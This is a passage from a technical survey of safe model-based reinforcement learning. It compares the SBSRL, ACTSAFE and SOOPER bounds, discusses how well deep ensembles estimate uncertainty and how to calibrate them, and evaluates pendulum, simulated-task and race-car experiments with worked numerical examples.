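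For Matérn kernels, the lower and upper bounds grow with different powers of 1/ε. In two dimensions with ν = 2.5, the lower bound grows as ε^(−2.8). Substituting the standard growth of γ into SageDynX's rate gives an upper bound that grows as about ε^(−4.7) if ε_c shrinks in proportion to ε. Making ε ten times smaller then multiplies the lower bound by about 630 and the upper bound by about 46,000. With noise, SageDynX cannot make ε arbitrarily small, so its guarantee does not cover the smallest values of ε.

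The bandit problem contains no danger, so the lower bound measures the difficulty of learning without the added difficulty of staying safe. The lower bound also suggests that the upper bounds for SBSRL and ACTSAFE are loose when there is little noise. It decreases as σ_w² decreases, as expected when measurements become more accurate. In the SBSRL proof, however, both λ and λ_s contain 1/σ_w, so halving σ_w multiplies the upper bound by roughly 16 if β and γ stay the same.

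### SBSRL against ACTSAFE on the pendulum

Vignola and colleagues compared the two ways of exploring on the simulated pendulum swing-up, with five random seeds. One version of ACTSAFE explored without regard to reward for three episodes and another for five, then both switched to maximising reward. SBSRL used its lower limit from the start. All the agents used Gaussian processes and the TS1 sampling scheme, so they differed only in how they explored.

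SBSRL approached an optimal policy in fewer episodes than either version of ACTSAFE. This is direct evidence that an agent can collect useful data while optimizing reward from the start. Some of the advantage comes from the design of the comparison, though, because ACTSAFE does not optimize reward in its first three or five episodes. Comparing SBSRL with a version of ACTSAFE that explores for only one episode would have been a harder test.

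The task also suits an agent that follows the reward. In every state, the agent loses reward in proportion to the square of the pendulum's angle from upright, with smaller penalties for speed and motor torque, so it can learn even from a failed attempt whether the pendulum got closer to its goal. The greedy policy was informative enough in the first episode that the lower limit hardly affected it. ACTSAFE's separate exploration stage had its clearest advantage on tasks with sparse rewards, which this comparison did not include.

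The pendulum also has only two state coordinates and one control, so an agent has few places to waste time learning irrelevant dynamics. The test supports the claim that SBSRL can learn faster than a two-stage method on an easy, low-dimensional task, but it cannot establish how the difference changes with dimension. It also did not include an exploration bonus, the method that the lower limit is meant to replace.

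### Choosing the threshold

According to the theory, a lower threshold d_σ leads to a better final policy but requires more exploration. Suppose the highest J_s of any certified policy is 0.1/√n after n episodes. With λ = 200 and a return between 0 and 10, the trade-off is:

| Threshold d_σ | Episodes before the agent drops the limit | Largest guaranteed shortfall, 2λd_σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 80 |
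| 0.02 | 25 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.0025 | 1,600 | 1 |

Halving the threshold makes exploration last four times as long. At 0.2, the agent is greedy from the start.

A threshold of zero also produces a greedy agent, because every policy satisfies it, so performance should be best at an intermediate threshold. Vignola and colleagues varied the starting threshold on the pendulum, again with five seeds, and found this pattern in the cumulative return. High thresholds soon made the agent greedy and very low ones slowed learning, which reduced the total reward.

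Cumulative return is higher when learning is fast, so the threshold that maximises it may not produce the best final policy. Someone who trains a machine for a week and then uses it for years may prefer a lower threshold than the one that scored best in the sweep.

The counting argument still works with the fixed, hand-set threshold of these tests. The resulting bound grows more slowly, on the order of γ²/d_σ², because the threshold no longer contains β. But the guarantee for the final policy is weaker, because λ grows with β and so does the possible shortfall of 2λd_σ.

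### Three costs of caution

An agent that learns safely can lose reward because it explores, because it is pessimistic about its model, and because some good policies remain unreachable. More data affects these losses differently.

The loss from exploration is temporary. In the race car example, the agent loses 4 in each of the forty episodes where it brakes hard instead of driving slowly, or 160 in total. It can then use what it has learned. SBSRL's theorem limits the number of exploratory episodes but not the loss in each.

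Pessimism lowers the reward even when the agent is not trying to explore, because the agent may have to reject a policy that is in fact safe. For example, ACTSAFE earned less on its swing-up tasks than versions that ignored model uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues isolate this loss in their regret proof by comparing the best safe policy with and without SOOPER's safety check, which sometimes switches to the cautious prior policy. The model's uncertainty limits the difference, so it shrinks as the agent collects data.

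SBSRL's safety margin Δ_ζ does not shrink in this way, because it depends on the closeness of the sampled models, which the designer chose at the start. In the Gaussian-process tests, Vignola and colleagues found that margins smaller than those ACTSAFE required were enough for safety. SBSRL's returns on the pendulum were nearly optimal, so pessimism cannot have reduced them much.

More data may never recover the reward lost because some policies are unreachable. Suppose the jump over a gap described earlier would earn 12 and the best reachable policy earns 8. An agent that earns 8 has no regret as SBSRL's theorem defines it, although it is 4 short of the true optimum.

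SOOPER's is the only one of the four bounds that also compares the agent with unreachable policies, but it relies on the strong safety assumption about the prior policy described earlier. That policy must also have some chance of trying any available action and still stay within the cost budget. This randomness probably helps the proof by providing data on actions that the safety check would otherwise block. The car at the edge of the gap would have to start with a policy that sometimes attempts the jump and is already known to be safe.

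## Estimating epistemic uncertainty with deep ensembles

The theory of uncertainty constraints uses Gaussian processes, but they are slow on large data sets because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points. An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with 625 million entries for the 25,000 transitions recorded with the race car.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also point out that a standard Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, so it does not learn which features of a high-dimensional input matter. It may treat two of the race car's 45-number inputs as dissimilar even if the difference has no effect on how the car moves. Vlastelica and colleagues regard Gaussian processes as suitable only for small data sets, few dimensions and smooth dynamics. A car's dynamics are not smooth when it hits a tyre, because its speed changes abruptly. Some approximations need less computation,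 but Diaz-Bone and colleagues warn that a common one can underestimate uncertainty away from the data.

### Training the networks

A probabilistic ensemble consists of K neural networks, often five, called its members. Each member k receives the state and action and outputs a mean μ_k and a variance v_k for every coordinate of the next state. The variance is the member's estimate of the noise. Training makes the observed next states as probable as possible, which for an observed value y means minimising the average of

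(y − μ_k)² / (2v_k) + ½ ln v_k

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the member's errors, and the second penalises a large variance. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. If that average is 0.04, the loss is about −0.30 for a variance of 0.01, −1.11 for 0.04 and −0.79 for 0.16.

The ensemble members differ because each starts from different random weights. Some methods also train each member on a different random selection of the data. Where data are plentiful, all members have to fit the same values. Where data are scarce, they can extrapolate differently, but they may not. No theorem like the one for Gaussian processes guarantees that their disagreement bounds the error.

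The variance estimate depends on using the right loss. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published code of RWM-U, a method that trains a policy for a four-legged robot inside a five-member ensemble and penalises disagreement between the members. The code draws a random prediction from each member's normal distribution and squares its error. On average this loss equals (y − μ_k)² + v_k, which is smallest at v_k = 0 however noisy the data are. On synthetic data with known noise, a network trained this way underestimated the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 22, while one trained with the likelihood loss came within 2 percent. RWM-U's developers had taken its low variance estimate as a sign that the environment contained little randomness.

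*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, by Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), prints a loss of the same form, although it describes the loss as maximum likelihood. The mistake does not directly affect the penalty in RWM-U, because the penalty uses only the means. It would matter more for a method such as Infoprop, whose uncertainty measure depends on the estimated noise.

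### Measuring disagreement

Suppose one picks a member at random and then draws a prediction from its distribution. With μ̄ as the average of the means, the variance of the result is

(1/K) Σ v_k + (1/K) Σ (μ_k − μ̄)²

The first part is the average predicted noise, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the means, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Its square root is the disagreement, which replaces the Gaussian process's σ.

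For example, five members predict that the car's next speed will be 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second. Their average is 1.1, and the disagreement is

√( (0.01 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 5 ) ≈ 0.21

If the last member had predicted 1.0, the disagreement would be about 0.06, so with an upper limit of 0.1, whether the agent may take the action depends on this one network. We cannot tell from the other four predictions whether it is badly trained or the only one that is right.

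Papers define disagreement differently, so a threshold from one may not suit another. Yao and colleagues divide by K − 1 and do not take the square root, which gives 0.055 and 0.005 for the same predictions, a ratio of 11 instead of about 3.3. Vlastelica and colleagues add the variance of the members' noise estimates, so a prediction counts as uncertain when the members agree on the mean but not on the noise.

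### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

A plan covers many steps, so a simulation needs a rule for which ensemble member predicts each step. It can use the same member throughout or pick a new one at every step. Vlastelica and colleagues pick a new one at every step when they estimate a plan's cost.

Suppose the five predictions above apply at every step of a ten-second drive, with one step per second and tyres 14 metres ahead. If each simulated run uses the same ensemble member throughout, the five possible distances are 10, 11, 9, 10 and 15 metres, and one run in five reaches the tyres. If each run picks a new member every second, the average distance is still 11 metres, but the standard deviation falls from 2.1 to 0.66 metres. Only about one run in 18,000 then reaches the tyres, because it would have to pick the fifth member at least eight times.

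Keeping one ensemble member for the whole run therefore preserves persistent errors, but five members then allow only five different futures for each plan, apart from noise. Switching members at every step allows almost ten million combinations over ten steps, including some that produce a crash only because one member's error early in the run is followed by another's later. However, many of these combinations do not match any fixed dynamics.

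*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) compared three rules for carrying an ensemble's predictions from one step to the next, using five simulated systems of differential equations, each with three levels of measurement noise. Trajectory sampling used the same ensemble member throughout each simulated run. Moment matching fitted a single normal distribution to all the predictions at every step and drew new states from it. The expectation method passed on only the mean prediction. The study measured calibration error by summing the squared gaps between nominal and actual coverage for nine prediction intervals, from 10 to 90 percent.

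| Rule | Average calibration error | Typical gap in coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory sampling | 0.075 | 9 percentage points | 11.48 |
| Expectation | 0.21 | 15 percentage points | 7.56 |
| Moment matching | 0.68 | 27 percentage points | 3.63 |

(The typical gap is the square root of the calibration error divided by nine.)

Moment matching gave the narrowest intervals and was badly overconfident, probably because it draws new states from a common distribution at every step, which lets errors cancel, as changing ensemble members does. Trajectory sampling was not always best. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, it had an error of 0.16 at the lowest noise level, against 0.002 for the expectation method. The test trajectories started from the same range of conditions as the training data, so the comparison does not cover unfamiliar states.

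The choice of rule can matter a lot for control. In older results that Shahid and Fleming reproduce, a planner with a probabilistic ensemble scored 7,100 on a simulated running robot with trajectory sampling, 5,700 with the expectation method and 200 with moment matching, but on a cart-pole all three scored between 180 and 183.

RWM-U's code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every member, so they all start each step from the same state. Singh found that after 100 steps, the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a calibrated normal distribution. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised this to 33 percent.

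Whether the ensemble members should start each step from the same state depends on the constraint. They should for calculating J_s, because λ already accounts for how one-step errors build up. But a safety test of where the car could end up requires each member to continue from its own predictions.

### How well disagreement matches error

Singh tested RWM-U's ensemble on ten 20-second recordings of the robot, all with the same gait on flat ground. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and prediction error was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Some of this correlation is expected because errors grow as predictions reach further ahead, but disagreement ranked the errors better than the step count did.

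The ensemble's disagreement was too small even for predictions one step ahead, where the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement. One cause is that the members share most of their layers and 89 percent of their parameters, so their predictions differ only in how the unshared layers process the shared layers' output.

Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on two recordings held out from training. The squared error at one step was 7.6 times what the ensemble's disagreement implied with shared layers, and 2.6 times with five fully separate networks. After 100 steps, with each member fed its own previous predictions, the true value fell within one standard deviation 46 percent of the time for the shared ensemble and 60 percent for the separate one. These figures rest on only four independent stretches of data. A larger test with 20 stretches gave 42 percent for the shared ensembles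 and 48 percent for separate networks, this time with only three members. Training the networks separately reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it.

If disagreement is too small by the same factor everywhere, good ranking is enough, because a designer can divide any upper or lower limit on disagreement by that factor. But for the published RWM-U model, the factor needed to restore coverage grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps, so no single correction works for both.

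Ensembles can also overestimate error. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict how fast an instability grows in the plasma of a fusion device. Their disagreement rose with distance from the training data (rank correlation 0.73). The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the least disagreement (below 5 per second) and 18.3 in the quarter with the most (above 25). A normal distribution with a standard deviation above 25 would imply an average error above 20, so the disagreement in that last quarter was slightly too large.

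*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that average figures like these can hide poor calibration in rare, dangerous situations. Suppose 2 percent of the race car's test data are fast turns. A model whose intervals contain none of the outcomes in fast turns but 97 percent of the others still achieves 95 percent coverage overall. The survey recommends comparing the uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with the uncertainty just before a safety violation.

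### Gaps in the data

An exploring agent depends on uncertainty estimates where it has no data. In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested such estimates on eight standard regression data sets. They sorted each data set by one input and removed the middle third from training. They repeated this ten times per data set, using different inputs for sorting where possible.

The ensemble had ten networks with different initial parameters. Each network was trained with random weights on the data points, which left out about 37 percent of them. The comparison method, epistemic neural networks, uses a prior function to create uncertainty. A prior function g is a random function that stays fixed during training. A second network c learns to cancel g at the training inputs, so c + g is close to zero there. Away from the data, c + g varies from one random prior to the next, and its spread over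 ten priors serves as the uncertainty estimate.

The choice of prior function g matters because c may cancel g in the gap between training inputs as well as at the inputs themselves. Suppose g(x) = 0.5x and the training inputs lie near 0 and near 10. The simplest function that cancels g at both ends is the line −0.5x, which also cancels g at x = 5, where there are no data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that priors made from ordinary random networks were nearly straight lines over the range of their synthetic example. They therefore built priors from many random cosine waves, which vary throughout the gap. A length scale sets how quickly the waves vary, much as in a Gaussian process kernel.

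The table shows averages over the eight data sets. Detection is the chance that a badly predicted point in the gap has higher uncertainty than a familiar point, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Epistemic networks, ordinary random prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Epistemic networks, wave prior with length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

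On three of the eight data sets, the ensemble's detection score was below 0.58, so an upper limit on its disagreement would have let through many badly predicted points. The wave prior was clearly better at finding gaps, although this result uses the best of the five length scales tested.

The ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with the size of the error. One reason may be that c and g never use the observed outcomes, so they cannot reflect that some familiar regions are harder to predict than others. No method in this test was best at both detection, which an upper limit needs to keep the agent out of unfamiliar regions, and correlation, which a penalty needs to grow with the error.

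Wave priors also require choosing a length scale, which brings back an assumption that neural networks seemed to make unnecessary. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for their exploration algorithm separately for each task after trial runs, using 1 for three tasks and 7.5 for two.

### Recalibration

A simpler remedy is to measure the errors on data held out from training and rescale the disagreement to match. Singh fitted a separate scaling factor for each prediction length on nine of the robot's recordings and tested it on the tenth. After rescaling, intervals of one standard deviation contained close to the target of 68 percent of outcomes at every length. However, at 100 steps, intervals of two standard deviations contained only 84 percent of outcomes, compared with 95 percent for a normal distribution. Very large errors, which are the most likely to cause a crash, were still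 more common than the rescaled model implied.

Results were mixed on recordings not used for training. Coverage across all recordings combined was 67 percent at 100 steps, but only 72 of 180 individual checks met the calibration criterion.

Conformal prediction does not assume normally distributed errors. Its basic form divides each held-out error by the predicted uncertainty, sorts the ratios and uses a high-ranking one as the multiplier for new intervals. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses a similar approach to calibrate an approximate dynamics model to a user-chosen failure rate. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets its uncertainty thresholds using whole held-out trajectories, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. With one error value per trajectory, the basic method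 needs at least 19 trajectories for 95 percent coverage and 99 for 99 percent.

The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Safe exploration breaks this condition because the agent chooses new policies to reach states it has not yet seen. A scaling factor calibrated on slow laps may be far too small for the first fast turn. Where the ensemble members agree exactly, their disagreement is zero and remains zero whatever the factor.

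### Ensemble size

Shahid and Fleming observed that prediction intervals generally widened as they added ensemble members and then levelled off. If the ensemble was still overconfident at that point, adding more members did not help. A larger ensemble gives a more accurate estimate of how much networks trained in this way differ, but it does not make them differ more.

The gain in accuracy can still be useful. Suppose the predictions of networks trained in this way follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The disagreement among five networks would then lie between about 0.03 and 0.15 in 95 percent of cases, and the disagreement among twenty would lie between about 0.07 and 0.13. If the upper limit on disagreement were 0.1, retraining a small ensemble on the same data could change which states the agent may enter. The fusion study allowed for its small ensemble by using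 Student's t-distribution, which widens a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 2.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

Adding members to an ensemble makes a worst-case test stricter, even after the disagreement between members has levelled off, because the test uses the most pessimistic member's prediction. If predictions are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it.

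### What happens when the estimate is wrong

Suppose all the race car's data come from slow driving, in which the car goes where it is steered. All five networks may learn this rule and apply it to fast turns, where the real car would slide into the tyre barrier. Their disagreement is then close to zero even though their error is large. To keep the car safe, something other than the ensemble, such as a cautious fallback policy, must prevent the turn.

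| Constraint | Disagreement too low | Disagreement too high |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | admits dangerous states | blocks safe states and may leave no permitted action |
| Worst-case test over the members | passes unsafe policies | rejects safe policies, possibly including the starting policy |
| Lower limit | ends exploration too early | accepts visits that teach the agent little |

For the lower limit, we can use the earlier example with a threshold of 0.0025, where the slow drive has a return of 5, hard braking 1 and the fast line 8. Hard braking should have a J_s of 0.01. If the ensemble instead estimates 0.002, no certified policy reaches the threshold, so the agent drops the limit and keeps to the slow drive. With λ = 200, the stopping rule implies that the slow drive is at most 1 below the best reachable return, but it is actually 3 below.

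Suppose instead that the estimate for the slow drive is 0.003, although the correct value is 0.0002. The drive meets the limit and has a higher return than hard braking, so the agent repeats it. If the extra disagreement shrinks as data arrive, the overestimate only delays learning. If it comes from random differences in training that more data do not remove, the agent may repeat the drive forever and never meet the condition for stopping.

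The agent can correct some of these errors by collecting more data. If an upper limit wrongly admits a state, the agent may go there and discover the mistake, though perhaps only by crashing. But the agent collects no data in a state that the limit wrongly excludes, so that error can persist unless data from nearby states reduce the disagreement. With a lower limit, underestimates persist instead, because the agent has no reason to visit states that appear familiar.

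Using one ensemble for both safety and exploration can cause both problems at once. If its members wrongly agree about the fast line, that line may pass the safety test while hard braking falls below the lower limit and is ruled out as uninformative. The agent then skips the braking runs that could have exposed the error before the car hit the tyres.

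## Running the constraints on deep ensembles

SBSRL's theorems apply to Gaussian processes, but the version that drove the race car uses five neural networks. Vignola and colleagues call this version an empirical heuristic and state that the theorems do not cover it. The planning problem is the same, but almost every part of the solution method is different.

### Short simulations from real states

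The basic design comes from MBPO, an algorithm that Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). MBPO trains an ensemble on the real data, then runs many short simulations from states the real machine has visited. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the total reward still to come after a given action in a given state. Both networks learn from the simulated steps.

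The simulations are short because model errors build up. They start from states that an earlier policy visited, which may not be the states the new policy would reach. Each further step reduces this mismatch but adds model error. The bound that Janner and colleagues derive improves with another step after step h only if

γʰ ε_π > ε_m

where γ is the discount factor, ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the new policy. With γ = 0.99, a model error 90 percent as large as the change in policy justifies 11 steps, and one half as large justifies 69. If the error exceeds the change, the bound favours not using the model at all.

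SBSRL trains its actor and critics on a mixture of real and simulated steps, with a fixed number of updates per round. MBPO picks a network from the ensemble at random for every step, so one simulated run mixes the predictions of several networks. SBSRL instead keeps all five predictions throughout the run, so a persistent error in one network doesn't average out.

### One cost critic for five models

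A short simulation stops before the episode ends, so a critic has to supply the cost of the remaining steps. SBSRL's cost critic takes the index k of a network as an input, along with the state and action:

J_c(π, f_k) ≈ E[ Q_c(x, π(x), k) ]

Here f_k is the dynamics function learned by network k, and x is a starting state. This kind of critic is usually trained to match its estimate at one step to the cost of that step plus its estimate at the next state. In this case, network k predicts the next state.

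Suppose four networks predict a cost of 2 for the fast line past the tyres, and the fifth, which assumes less grip, predicts 40. A critic without the network's index could learn only the average, 9.6, which is within the budget of 15. With the index, the critic can output 40 for the fifth network, and the fast line fails the safety test.

LAMBDA, an older algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), already tested safety on several neural models. It applies the cost limit to the highest cost any sampled model predicts, which is equivalent to applying it to every model. However, the sampled models share one critic for each cost, so their predictions can differ only within the simulated steps. LAMBDA also plans with the highest predicted return, whereas SBSRL's planning problem uses the nominal one.

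SBSRL's uncertainty critic has the same form as its cost critic but sums the disagreement among the networks instead of the cost. Vignola and colleagues could reuse the design because J_s, like J_c, is an expected sum along a trajectory.

### Adjusting the weights during training

The Gaussian-process version penalises constraint violations with fixed weights. The neural version uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the weights as training proceeds. In the form that As and colleagues give for LAMBDA, let e = J_c − d be the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the budget. Training subtracts

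b e + ½ ρ e²

from the return, where b is the current multiplier and ρ sets the strength of the quadratic term. It then replaces b with b + ρe, or with zero if that sum is negative. (In the negative case, the penalty is a constant that does not affect the policy.)

For example, if the budget is 15, the predicted cost is 17, b is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, the penalty is 1.2 and b rises to 0.7. If the next policy has a predicted cost of 14, b falls to 0.6. While the predicted cost stays over budget, b keeps rising until lowering the cost is worth the lost reward. For the lower limit on uncertainty, e is the shortfall d_σ − J_s.

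This removes the need to guess a sufficiently large weight in advance. But the policy approaches the constraints only gradually, so it may still exceed the budget in one of the models when the agent starts running it on the machine.

### Where the theory stops applying

| Part | Theory | Neural version |
|---|---|---|
| Models for the safety test | Enough random functions that one is probably close to the truth | Five trained networks, with no guarantee that any is close |
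| Uncertainty | Gaussian-process σ with a proven error band | Disagreement without a proven band |
| Path for measuring J_s | Nominal model's trajectory | Each network's own trajectory |
| Reward and cost of a step | Known | Learned |
| Total cost of a policy | Exact expectation over an episode | Critic's estimate |
| Constraints | Met exactly | Approached through adjustable weights |

The critic adds error that the ensemble's disagreement does not measure. All five cost estimates come from the same critic network, so if it underestimates the cost of a hard collision for every index, the five estimates agree and the policy passes. The learned cost function has a similar weakness. The race car's collision cost depends on its kinetic energy, which quadruples when the speed doubles. If the data contain only light contacts, the agent has to extrapolate the cost of a crash from them.

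### Starting from recorded data

SBSRL first trains on recorded data, without controlling the machine, because an untrained network cannot predict danger. This offline stage produces the dynamics networks and critics that the agent starts with when it learns online. In the simulated tests, a mediocre and possibly unsafe policy collected the data. The safety results do not count any violations during that collection.

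The offline stage changes the algorithm only by setting d_σ to zero, which disables the lower limit. Vignola and colleagues note that one could instead reverse the constraint to keep J_s below a threshold. They did not need this in their experiments and kept the simpler version.

An upper limit is worth considering because a planner searches for high predicted returns, and some of these are high only because the model is wrong. Suppose the networks predict a return of 12 for a shortcut across a part of the floor with no data, but the real return is 3. An agent that can drive the shortcut discovers the error in one episode, while an agent with only recorded data can't correct it.

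*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) therefore subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward when training on fixed data. On standard offline benchmarks, it did substantially better than MBPO, which has no such penalty. Reversing SBSRL's constraint might also help on other data sets, although SBSRL's offline policy only has to be a good starting point, because online data can correct it later.

### Why the direction depends on the stage

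The bound on the model's error, |J_r(π, f) − J_r(π, μ)| ≤ λJ_s(π, μ), shows what a penalty can guarantee. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, J_r(π, μ) − λJ_s(π, μ). For every other policy π,

J_r(π̂, f) ≥ J_r(π̂, μ) − λJ_s(π̂, μ)
 ≥ J_r(π, μ) − λJ_s(π, μ)
 ≥ J_r(π, f) − 2λJ_s(π, μ)

So π̂ is at most 2λJ_s(π, μ) worse than π. If the recorded data cover a good policy well, that policy's J_s is low, and π̂ must be nearly as good. This holds even if the agent collects no more data.

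With an exploration bonus, the corresponding guarantee depends on the J_s of the policy the agent runs, so it improves as the agent gains experience. With a penalty, it depends on the J_s of the better policy, which the agent may never run. A penalty therefore suits a fixed data set, while a bonus suits an agent that can learn from what it tries.

Even with fixed data, the agent should not avoid all uncertainty. The recorded behaviour may be mediocre or come from a different task, so Yu and colleagues want the agent to be able to go beyond it. They prefer a soft penalty to a hard threshold because the penalty lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

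How long the agent will keep learning also matters. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) studied this in bandit problems in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*. An optimistic learner picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, and a pessimistic one picks the option with the highest lower bound.

Suppose option A has averaged 0.8 over 1,000 recorded trials, and option B 0.5 over only five. With their formula for the bounds and δ = 0.05, A's interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84 and B's from −0.11 to 1.11. The optimist picks B and the pessimist picks A. If B's true average is 0.5, the optimist needs about 11 more trials to rule it out and loses a total of 3.3 compared with choosing A. Exploring B is then a poor choice if only ten rounds remain. But if B's true average is 0.95, the pessimist stays with A and loses 0.15 per round, or 150 over 1,000 rounds.

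Sentenac and colleagues recommend starting pessimistically and gradually becoming more optimistic. At any point, their algorithm performs nearly as well as the better of pessimism and optimism. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same trade-off in reinforcement learning, where an optimistic agent can suddenly perform worse when it goes online and a pessimistic one can learn slowly. The paper argues for Thompson sampling over a gradual switch. Thompson sampling plans with one plausible model drawn at random.

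SBSRL changes its lower limit from zero to a positive value when the online stage begins. Its behaviour need not change abruptly, because the limit has no effect while the greedy policy is informative enough. The safety test is pessimistic in both stages. Uncertainty about the reward becomes worth exploring online, but a mistake about the tyres is also more serious because the car can now hit them.

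### Five simulated tasks

Vignola and colleagues tested the neural version on five simulated tasks: navigating to a goal, driving a race car, and controlling a humanoid, a cart-pole and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained five offline models from different random seeds on the same data set, then started five online runs from each model, for a total of 25 runs per task. Each run took less than an hour and a half on one graphics card.

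The experiments compared SBSRL with MBPO and with SOOPER, which has an exploration bonus and a cautious fallback policy. Both baselines started with a policy and critics from the same offline runs as SBSRL. SBSRL stayed within the safety budget in every online episode on all five tasks and earned more reward than the baselines that were also safe. MBPO, which has no added pessimism, exceeded the budget on some tasks.

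If the 25 runs were independent, a method that violates the budget in 11 percent of runs would stay within it in all 25 only about one time in twenty. But the runs are not independent, because each group of five shares an offline model and all 25 share a data set. They show that SBSRL tolerates different random seeds in training, but not how it would perform with a worse data set.

The comparison with SOOPER tests a lower limit against an exploration bonus, but the two algorithms also enforce safety differently, and either difference could explain SBSRL's higher reward. SOOPER's fallback policy in this comparison also came from SBSRL's offline stage. In their own offline experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy with uncertainty penalties on both reward and cost, so SOOPER might have performed differently with a policy trained that way.

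A second comparison changed only the safety test, applying the budget to the average of the five cost estimates. This version would have accepted the fast line in the earlier example, whose estimates averaged 9.6. SBSRL met the safety constraint in all 25 runs on every task and earned about as much reward as this version, so pessimism reduced reward very little here, unlike in some of the ACTSAFE experiments.

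### How many networks

On the cart-pole, Vignola and colleagues also varied the number of networks, again with 25 runs for each size. Five networks were enough to keep the agent safe throughout learning. With larger ensembles, the agent stayed further below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

This is expected, since a test that every network must pass becomes stricter as networks are added. If the networks' cost predictions for a policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and the budget is 15, a policy that just passes typically has a mean prediction of about 12.7 with five networks and 11.3 with twenty.

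The ensemble creates a safety margin without an explicit calculation. Unlike the fixed margin Δ_ζ in the theory, this margin depends on disagreement between the networks, so it disappears when they agree, even if they are all wrong. The cart-pole is one of the simpler tasks, so the sweep does not establish how the margin changes with ensemble size on a humanoid.

### The race car

In the hardware test, SBSRL controlled the race car 60 times a second. The networks' 45 inputs cover five time steps, each with seven state values and two commands. After training on the 25,000 recorded transitions, the agent learned online for 75 episodes with a cost budget of 15, updating its model after each episode. Vignola and colleagues repeated this with three random seeds.

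The baseline was again the version that limits only the average cost estimate. It and SBSRL started with the same dynamics networks and critics. SBSRL earned more reward than the offline policy and stayed safe throughout, while the baseline had higher costs during training.

This is good evidence that testing every network matters on a real machine, since the two versions differ only in this. Three seeds give little information about how often SBSRL would fail, because a method that exceeds the budget in half of its runs would still stay within it in all three runs one time in eight. The published curves show the mean cost and its standard error, which can also hide a bad run. For example, costs of 5, 5 and 20 have a mean of 10 and a standard error of 5, although one of them is well over the budget.

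Both versions had the lower limit on uncertainty, so the experiment does not test whether the limit helped. Testing that would require one run of the same car with the lower limit set to zero online, and another with an exploration bonus in place of the limit. Because the first run is missing, the improvement over the offline policy could have come entirely from greedy learning on new data.

The task may not need much deliberate exploration either. Vignola and colleagues followed the experimental setup of Wendl and colleagues, in which the car earns reward at each step for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for being near it, minus penalties for large or abrupt commands. The agent can therefore learn which behaviour made progress even from a run that stops short of the goal. A task that rewards the car only at the goal would be a harder test of the lower limit, because a greedy agent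 could drive for many episodes without any sign of what to improve.
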